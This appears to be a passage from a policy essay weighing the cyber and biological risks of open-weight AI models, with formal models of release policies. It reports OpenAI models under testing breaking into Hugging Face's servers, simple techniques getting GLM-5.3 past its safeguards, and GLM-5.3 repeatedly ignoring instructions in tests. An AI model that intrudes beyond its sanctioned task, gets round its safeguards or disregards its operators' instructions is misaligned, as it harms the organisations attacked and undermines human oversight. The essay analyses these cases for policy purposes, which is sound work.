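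But sharing a fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can read a published fix and work out which flaw it corrects. At *x* = 0.1, ten attackers and ten defenders together find about 88 of the 100 flaws. A user who never updates the program is exposed to all 88, compared with 65 if the defenders had never looked. Greater numbers therefore help defense only if defenders share their fixes and users install them.

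In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. In May, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

The illustration is too simple. It assumes people search independently, but people who all download the same model will tend to find the same flaws. Ten attackers would then find not much more than one, and a defender who runs the model first can fix most of what they would find. The illustration also leaves out the new flaws programmers add every week, and it counts flaws rather than damage. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, repeats the common argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against everything. By that standard, three remaining flaws could be as bad as 23. In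 practice, an attacker often has to combine several flaws to get through several layers of protection, so reducing the number of flaws still helps.

The later, defensive phase may never arrive if defenders don't invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies spend money on defense. An attacker who spends something has an advantage over a defender who spends nothing. A bank may soon be searching its software at *x* = 0.9 while a small-town clinic is still close to zero, and the clinic's attackers can use the same models as the bank's attackers.

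Some technologies have no defensive phase. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between technologies, with missiles likely to favor offense. If a country's defenses stop 90 percent of incoming missiles and ten are fired, one gets through and the country loses one city. If both sides build ten times as much and the defenses still stop 90 percent, ten missiles get through and the country loses ten cities.

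### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Dafoe applied the same idea to publishing knowledge. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that the delay was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these critics had borrowed conclusions from a field that is unusually favorable to defenders.

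The harm from a publication depends on whether attackers can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. Most of the benefit goes to people skilled enough to apply the publication but not skilled enough to do without it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in the zone depends on what someone publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, while a finished tool helps people with hardly any skill. Model weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

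Defenders benefit from knowledge only if it is new to them and they can act on it. Somebody has to work on a solution, an effective one has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders much less when the flaw is in locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe use uranium enrichment as their extreme case. Publishing the details in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own, because centrifuge designs are no use for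 building bomb shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the lock more than the software flaw, because AI can imitate people. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploits people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their AI to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases. They set aside accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, so their conclusion isn't a complete case for secrecy.

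Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the popular excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, they all publish, so the two think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

The most heated dispute of 2026 is about AI that finds flaws in software, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness worked best. This makes it an unusually favorable test of premise 4. However, publishing a model that finds flaws is quite different from publishing a flaw. A researcher who reports a flaw gives the software's maker what it needs to fix it, usually before anyone else hears about it. Publishing a model lets everyone look for unreported flaws, and defenders still have to find them before they can fix them.

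### The Hugging Face incident

Advocates of open weights have one very good example. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff needed to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, and it helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from being sent outside the company.

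The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a defender who is responding to an attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced for the test. GLM-5.2 was weaker than either but could still help the defender, because reading a log is easier than breaking into a network.

*when guardrails go wrong*, an editorial from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defense easier. That is fair for this defender, but one case can't establish whether open models help defenders more often than they help attackers, and this case is unusual. The intruders were closed models inside a leading laboratory, so the case provides no evidence of how much damage people do with open ones. GLM-5.2 analyzed a break-in that had already succeeded.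 And Hugging Face has its own hardware and some of the world's best AI engineers, which a small company under attack would not have.

OpenAI's trusted access program was another possible remedy besides open weights. It gives approved defenders more freedom to use OpenAI's models for security work, and Hugging Face was soon admitted. If Hugging Face had joined a month earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would still have had to send the passwords to another company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

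### What attackers gained from GLM-5.3

Two months later, Anthropic published evidence for the opposite side. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got GLM-5.3 to help attackers despite its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

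Although Anthropic was evaluating a competitor, its main point doesn't depend much on the exact percentages. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Someone who downloads the weights can remove all these safeguards.

A safeguard can fail by refusing a defender or by helping an attacker. Hosted models refused Hugging Face's defenders. A downloaded GLM-5.3 avoids this problem but will almost certainly help attackers too. The developer of a hosted model can at least try to reduce both kinds of failure by checking who its users are and giving approved users more freedom. Z.ai objects that this leaves out open-source maintainers and small security teams, who are unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted American model. Fixes from these defenders would protect everyone else.

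Those defenders have gained something. Axios reported that Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This is the kind of sharing that helps defenders in the example of the 100 flaws. But Z.ai ran the scans itself and could have done so without publishing its models' weights.

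The best evidence on whether fixes arrive in time comes from an experiment on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can read a security fix before it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to build an attack on the current version. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours to build.

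The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 developing it, so a beginner with $1,000 could not have repeated it from scratch. They spent about as much attacking Google Chrome and never broke in. Against the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also had to combine the published fix with a second, undisclosed flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the next version after the researchers reported it. Attacking Firefox with an open model therefore made it safer, but only because the researchers reported what they found instead of exploiting it.

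The same experiment shows why a head start for defenders isn't enough. Projects that give trusted organizations early access to strong models produce many more fixes, and each fix is also a clue for attackers until users have it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that still leaves attackers enough time if an attack takes less than two days to build. The researchers make no claim about which side open models favor overall.

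Other tests confirm that GLM-5.3 can do more than find individual flaws. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. This is a problem for defenders who want to run it on their own networks, because a hospital, for example, can't tolerate a tool that sometimes breaks things, while an attacker can.

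### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks are harder to interpret than tests. In August the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is a program that directs a model through a long task. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the finding doesn't prove that the attackers used an open-weight model.

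On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, since an immediate wave of disasters would have been hard to miss. But investigators often can't identify an attacker's model. Hugging Face couldn't, even with a complete log, and the public learned which models were responsible because OpenAI admitted it.

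Later that month, a rush of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. People in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But Lambert also thought the heavy workload of responders looked like the system working, because more people and money were going into repairs. Lambert expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

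Both readings fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. If most software is still on the left side of the table, where better tools help attackers, we would expect a difficult period even if defenders eventually win. Zhang cites early polling of experts that also suggests offense has an advantage, at least in the short term. A count of disclosed flaws can't settle which side has the advantage, because it includes only flaws that defenders now know about and leaves out the dangerous ones.

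Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, is more optimistic. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Saxe also argues that defenders have more to gain, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organization by traditional means, so AI can't improve its chances much, while defenders who are losing have strong reason to adopt AI quickly. AI that writes deceptive messages has been available for years, but attackers haven't transformed their operations with it.

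The point about skilled teams is true but leaves out most potential attackers. Experts are too skilled to fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. An open model most helps people who wanted to attack a hospital but didn't know how. The numerical advantage Saxe describes also depends on those many defenders using AI and sharing what they find.

Saxe's argument supports hosted access at least as well as open weights. Saxe writes that attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse, and that they can make an open model more useful by removing its safety training and teaching it more about hacking. Saxe therefore wants strong hacking abilities to be widely available in monitored closed models, which would give defenders "an unfair advantage". Saxe also wants American companies to publish more open weights, which would give up part of that advantage. ChinaTalk's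 *cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with Saxe, covers the claim that AI has favored defenders so far and the possibility that governments could turn models like GLM and Kimi into billion-dollar cyber weapons.

Older forms of security will stop some of these attacks whichever models people use. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) cites experts who argue that established security practices can largely control the threat from AI agents. For example, limiting what each employee's account can reach restricts human and AI intruders alike. But many organizations had not adopted such practices before AI made attacks cheaper.

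For software, premise 4 is plausible in the long run and for organizations that update quickly, but doubtful for the next few years and for anyone who updates slowly. The gap between fast and slow updaters may matter more than the average level of protection, because attackers can choose their targets.

### Why biology is different

A software company can copy a patch for almost nothing, but somebody has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, transport it and persuade a person to take it. For some viruses, scientists don't know how to make a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has none after four decades of research. Publishing how to make a virus that has no vaccine would give defenders very little they could use.

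The COVID-19 pandemic shows how slow even a successful defense can be. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and researchers in the United States designed a vaccine within days, but American regulators did not authorize one until December. By then the world had recorded more than 1.5 million deaths, and most people waited months longer for a dose.

A disease also spreads by itself while defenders are working. Computer worms do this too, but engineers can disconnect a network or restore it from backups, while deaths from a disease are irreversible. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the number doubles every week. After 14 weeks, about 1.6 million people have been infected. The G7 countries have backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, or about 14 weeks. Even a defense that met this ambitious goal would come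 after the disease had reached a great many people.

By the same arithmetic, if AI could cut the response from 14 weeks to seven, the outbreak would have reached only about 12,800 people. AI can speed up vaccine design, but much of the response time goes to testing the vaccine on people and building up production. AI might help more by detecting an outbreak sooner. Several good defenses also work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. For example, masks and cleaner indoor air protect against most airborne diseases, including ones that haven't been designed yet.

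Experts tend to think AI favors attackers, though the evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains how attackers could have the advantage even if defenders always have the better model. A very capable system for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system. The lag of several months between closed and open models at least gives defenders time to fix software, but in biology there may be no good fix to find.

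Open models already contain a good deal of biological knowledge. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and tacit laboratory knowledge, which textbooks tend to leave out. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and that other leading open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the model even though its researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk.

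But the knowledge to pass a written test isn't enough to make a weapon. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and enough practical skill to keep a pathogen alive, and may need many attempts that a model can't carry out. These obstacles are the best reason to think that biology favors attackers less than the theory suggests. They protect the public however well models answer questions, as long as suppliers check who is buying. AI could still weaken them by explaining why an experiment failed or by directing automated laboratory equipment.

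Diffusion also does less for defenders in biology because there are fewer of them to reach. Thousands of volunteers maintain the software that everyone depends on, and no approval program is likely to include them all. Vaccines come from a much smaller number of companies, universities and public agencies. A developer could check those institutions and give them hosted access to its best biological model, which would help them more than a weaker model they could download. Some legitimate researchers in poorer countries would miss out, and others would run into the kind of refusals that frustrated Hugging Face, but these harms would be easier to correct than a pandemic.

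A developer that publishes a model's weights can't easily release only the abilities that favor defenders. A model that helps a volunteer repair an open-source program may also be able to give advice on growing a virus. Training the model to refuse biological questions helps little, because users can undo that training. The developer could try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but would have to be sure this had worked before publishing.

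## Whom restriction delays: a formal comparison of release policies

Premise 6 is that restriction would not hold anyway, but a restriction can fail for some people long before it fails for others. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a withheld model within months, while a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait until somebody publishes one. The restriction would then delay the volunteer more than the agency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this problem to compare four ways of releasing a dangerous AI system.

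### Risk compared with what?

Commey's model develops the older idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing it. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

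Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the internet. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the risk from faked sexual images of real people. They wrote this in February 2024, long before an open model could build a working attack on a browser.

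Developers have since adopted the idea. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave extra weight to this comparison before it published gpt-oss, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), joint guidance for developers from Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, also uses marginal risk.

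Assessing marginal risk has a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model is only 5 percent riskier than the last, every release looks harmless, but the risk doubles after about 15 releases. The report therefore recommends that developers or regulators set a limit on tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method couldn't settle release decisions by itself, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. Commey's model weighs both and divides the people who would get the AI into groups.

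### Three groups and four policies

The model starts with a laboratory that has already trained an AI useful for both attack and defense. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can get a substitute even if the laboratory withholds its AI, perhaps by stealing the weights, distilling the AI or using a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries lack those means and mostly act when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organizations that protect their own software and systems.

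The laboratory has four options:

- **Controlled access:** the AI stays on the laboratory's servers or with approved users.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the AI immediately, and everyone else can download it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** anyone can download the AI immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** anyone can download the AI immediately, with hardly any safeguards.

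Safeguards may be worth publishing even if people can remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but that they make the AI 13 percent less useful to defenders and don't hinder sophisticated adversaries at all.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a good enough substitute. Commey gives these waits an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long someone has already waited. At a rate of *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 1.43 years. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, its total rate is the sum of their rates.

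### Who waits longer

Commey measures how much access each group has under restriction, discounting later access at a rate, *ρ*, of 0.35 per year. Access a year from now therefore counts for about 70 percent as much as access today.

Someone who gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it forever has discounted access of *e*^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. When *T* is exponential with rate *λ*, the average value of *e*^(−*ρT*) is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). Expected discounted access is therefore

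*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

This gives sophisticated adversaries 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90. Immediate release would give everybody 1/0.35 = 2.86. Since *A* rises with *λ*, restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

| Group | Access under restriction | Access after release | Gain from release |
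|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Distributed defenders | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic adversaries, if they can find no substitute | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The first two rows support premise 6, because release helps defenders more than it helps the adversaries who would have got around the restriction. But restriction still denies those adversaries some benefit, and opportunistic adversaries gain the most from release. Commey doesn't give the opportunistic group a waiting time in the full model, but notes that a group with almost no access to substitutes gets nearly the full benefit of a release.

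Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues less formally that restriction pushes AI use into places nobody supervises, unless governments offer a supervised alternative. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Only 39 countries host public cloud-computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. This is reasonable evidence that well-funded buyers can get around restrictions while poorer defenders struggle, but it doesn't show how long either group waits for a particular capability.

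Restriction can also delay adversaries longer than defenders. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, 82 percent of adversaries would still lack a substitute, compared with 22 percent of defenders. Release would therefore add about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders at that date. Dangerous biology might fit this example if universities and vaccine companies could get approved access quickly and terrorists had no good way to get a substitute.

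Even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, release can help them more if the AI is much more useful for attack. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the AI is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

### When release beats control

In a simplified version of the model, harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do. Let *H* be the harm per year that sophisticated adversaries would do with the AI. Release allows that harm to begin immediately, while control only delays it until they find a substitute. A higher *λ*, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, shortens this delay and so always makes release look better relative to control.

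Now suppose these adversaries could never find a substitute. Release would then usually be worse than control, and we can write the difference as a fraction *θ* of *H* per year, after counting all other costs and benefits. Release becomes better once the adversaries' rate passes

*λ** = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

If *θ* is 0.75, the threshold is 0.35 × 0.75/0.25 = 1.05. Release is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 11 months on average. If *θ* is 0.9, the cutoff falls to about four months.

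There is no threshold if *θ* is 1 or more. Opportunistic misuse and the permanent harms of publishing then outweigh the benefits even without counting the sophisticated adversaries, so control is better even if foreign spies copy the AI on the day the laboratory finishes it. There is also no threshold if *θ* is zero or less, because release is then better even if the spies never get a copy.

Premise 6 is therefore not enough to justify release. If a hostile government will soon have the same AI, withholding it won't stop that government, but it might still stop thousands of less capable people. An advocate of release also has to show either that those people would do less harm than the defenders would prevent, which is close to premise 5, or that those people would get a substitute too.

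### How long a head start has to be

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, the window lasts *τ* years and *λ* is the adversaries' rate, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the window never ends, and the part in parentheses accounts for the deadline. Commey's baseline for *μ* is 2.5, which means protection takes about five months on average to put in place. A three-month window then succeeds about 42 percent of the time, a one-year window about 70 percent, and an endless window only 72 percent.

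In Commey's unfavorable case, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance of success to about 20 percent. A laboratory in this position should spend its effort on helping defenders install fixes rather than on delaying the release further.

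*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that giving the defender a head start helps. It models a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory chooses how many weeks the defender has the new AI before the attacker gets it, and the defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit software flaws. The attacker must find a flaw and build an attack. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks until every user has installed it.

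Landolt and colleagues asked five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a given week. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the estimates imply that the attacker is ready after about seven weeks on average, while the defender ships a fix after about ten. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, it needs almost twelve weeks, and the defender usually ships first.

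In this game, progress that reaches both sides equally does little for the defender. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides Mythos Preview instead of the much older GPT-4o, attacks became more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed. Those losses fell by 28 percent when the defender got Mythos Preview before the attacker. With the cost of delay they assumed, the best head start was 24 weeks. When they drew inputs at random from the experts' estimates, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of draws.

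However, Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get the new AI or a substitute until the window ends. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries would have about a 35 percent chance of finding one within 24 weeks. Their result is a good reason to give defenders access first, but it probably overstates how much protection a long window provides.

### Which policy does best

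For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm grows more than proportionally as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. The baseline scores are −1.07 for a defender-first window of 1.72 years, −1.11 for safeguarded open weights, −1.46 for controlled access and −1.96 for minimally restricted open weights. Higher scores are better, but the units have no natural meaning. Commey doesn't recommend a 1.72-year window, because this best length was close to the model's two-year maximum.

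Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, including the speed of substitution and the amount of opportunistic misuse, and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8 percent.

These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose a range for each input and spread the 2,048 combinations evenly across those ranges without evidence that each combination is equally likely. The finding that open weights were best most often therefore partly reflects the choice of ranges. Control was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones, just behind safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

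How the results change with each input is more useful. The table compares how often control was best in the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

| Input | Control is best, lowest quarter | Control is best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
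| One-time cost of controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Faster substitution makes control less attractive, as premise 6 implies. But opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access matter more in these tests, so two people who agree about how quickly restrictions fail could easily disagree about release.

Hardware affects the result too, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. When Commey added a delay between download and effective use to the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first window only if defenders put the AI to work sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running the largest open models concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. If so, opportunistic misuse is lower, which favors release, but the cost also keeps small hospitals and volunteer maintainers from using the models for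 defense.

### Where the substitutes come from

Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, but the waits often end on the same day. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, spies and volunteer maintainers could download it at the same moment. If rivals' open releases account for 0.60 of both baseline rates, the discounted time during which only adversaries have a substitute falls from 0.45 years to 0.24. Control's baseline score improves to about −1.37, still well behind the score for safeguarded open weights.

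This adjustment doesn't account for opportunistic adversaries, who can also download a rival's model. Commey fixes their misuse under the control policy at 4 percent of its level under minimally restricted release, however many substitutes appear. Counting the additional misuse would make the control policy look worse, though counting the wider benefits of the rival's model, which Commey also omits from that policy's score, would make it look better.

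The exponential distribution is also a doubtful fit. It assumes that, if none has appeared yet, a substitute is as likely to appear in one week as in any other, whereas AISI found that open models matched frontier models' hacking ability four to seven months later. With a six-month window, Commey's baseline defenders would finish in time about 71 percent of the time if the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, but about 50 percent of the time if the wait were exponential and averaged six months. The model may therefore understate the value of a head start when the capability lag is fairly predictable. AISI's lag isn't a direct measure of the waits in Commey's model, though, because a spy may steal a model sooner and a hospital may take much longer to use a published one.

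*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) helps explain why rivals keep publishing substitutes. It models a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. Publishing a model brings help from outside researchers, but competitors learn from it too, so a developer publishes if it gains more than its best competitor does.

Suppose the leader has made 100 units of progress and a follower 70. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 units from outside help and the leader gains 2, which narrows the gap slightly. If the leader publishes, it also gains 5, but the follower gains 20, which halves the gap. So the follower publishes and the leader doesn't, which roughly matches the behavior of Chinese and American developers in 2026. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare as total scientific progress and leave out misuse, so their model can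 help explain why developers publish, but not whether publishing makes anyone safer.

If followers usually have a reason to publish, a single laboratory that withholds its AI can't prevent substitutes, but a government or a treaty might. In the example above, a rule that stopped all open releases would lower both rates by 0.60. Sophisticated adversaries' access would fall from 2.09 to 1.43, but defenders' access would fall further, from 1.90 to 0.63. A one-year defender-first window would succeed 83 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. Because a broad restriction can leave most defenders further behind the adversaries while giving selected defenders more time to prepare, it is especially important to select enough of the right defenders.

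Commey takes the speed of substitution as given. That is reasonable for one laboratory deciding about one model, but for the whole industry, that speed depends partly on the decisions that premise 6 is supposed to justify.

### Catastrophe and concentrated power as inputs

Commey chose the baseline numbers to illustrate the model, and states that nobody has measured six of the quantities it needs, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. Some of the six could be measured fairly easily. For example, a laboratory that gives defenders early access could record how many install protection and how long they take.

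The risk of catastrophe is harder to measure, and the model takes it as an input. Opportunistic misuse enters the model as a roughly constant yearly loss from small attackers. A separate one-time loss covers harm that follows from being unable to recall a published AI model, and its baseline value is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. Suppose publication adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. The added expected loss of 1 unit is enough to make controlled access the best policy at the baseline. If the chance were 1 in a million, the catastrophe would hardly affect the ranking, but the model can't be used to estimate that chance.

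The comparison gives even less detail about the risks of concentrated control, which matter most to many advocates of diffusion. A single number represents political capture, theft from the developer and simultaneous failures of a shared service. Its baseline value is zero, so the baseline ranking assumes that concentrated control carries none of these risks. When the number is above zero, controlled access receives the full penalty, a defender-first window receives part of it depending on how long the window lasts, and open weights receive none.

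Raising this cost therefore always favors immediate release. Across the range Commey tested, from 0 to 0.65, the share of cases in which control was best fell by about half. The baseline ranking is more sensitive, since immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first window of any length once the cost passes about 0.11. That threshold is less than a third of the 0.38 that Commey assigns to being unable to recall the published weights.

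But assigning open weights no penalty for concentrated power assumes that publishing one AI ends that danger. The laboratory would still have its computers, its staff and perhaps a stronger unreleased model. If publication removed only a quarter of the danger, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.43 before immediate release beat every defender-first window. If publication removed none, all four policies would receive the same penalty, so even a very large one would give no reason to publish.

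## Catastrophe caused by many small actors

Commey's model takes the chance of a catastrophe as an input, and premise 5 concerns that chance, holding that the harm small actors can do stays survivable. Almost everyone who downloads a model such as GLM-5.3 wants to write code or save money, which makes the premise sound reasonable, but even if the danger from one user is negligible, the danger from a million may be serious.

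Suppose each of *N* people has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe this year, and they act independently. The chance that one person doesn't cause one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is almost exactly *N* times *p* when that chance is small. For a million people, it is about 0.1 percent if *p* is one in a billion and about 63 percent if *p* is one in a million.

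### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies or governments each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, perhaps through an AI-enabled coup. The formula gives a total yearly risk of about 2.5 percent. A million small actors would produce the same total if each had a yearly chance of about 1 in 40 million.

This comparison assumes that the small actors replace the powerful ones, which has mostly not happened so far. If the five powerful actors remain as dangerous as before, the total rises to about 4.9 percent, and no value of *p* above zero makes the trade worthwhile. If the small actors halve the risk from each of the five, the total gets worse only when each small actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds about 1 in 80 million. If they reduce it by only a tenth, the limit is about 1 in 400 million.

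The limit also depends on how bad each catastrophe is, whether people can recover from it, and how many attempts defenders stop. The table compares expected harm in the earlier, simple case in which small actors replace the five.

| Change to the illustration | Yearly chance per small actor that makes expected harm equal |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 40 million |
| Small actors' catastrophes do a tenth as much lasting harm | 1 in 4 million |
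| Defenders stop nine attempts in ten | 1 in 4 million, counting attempts |
| Both of these | 1 in 400,000, counting attempts |
| Small actors' catastrophes do ten times as much lasting harm | 1 in 400 million |
| Only 10,000 small actors are capable of one | 1 in 400,000 |

Recoverability could favor either diffusion or concentration. A country can recover from an epidemic that kills 1 percent of its people, while a dictatorship that AI protects from rebellion might last for centuries. That comparison favors diffusion, but it would not hold for a disease that kills everyone.

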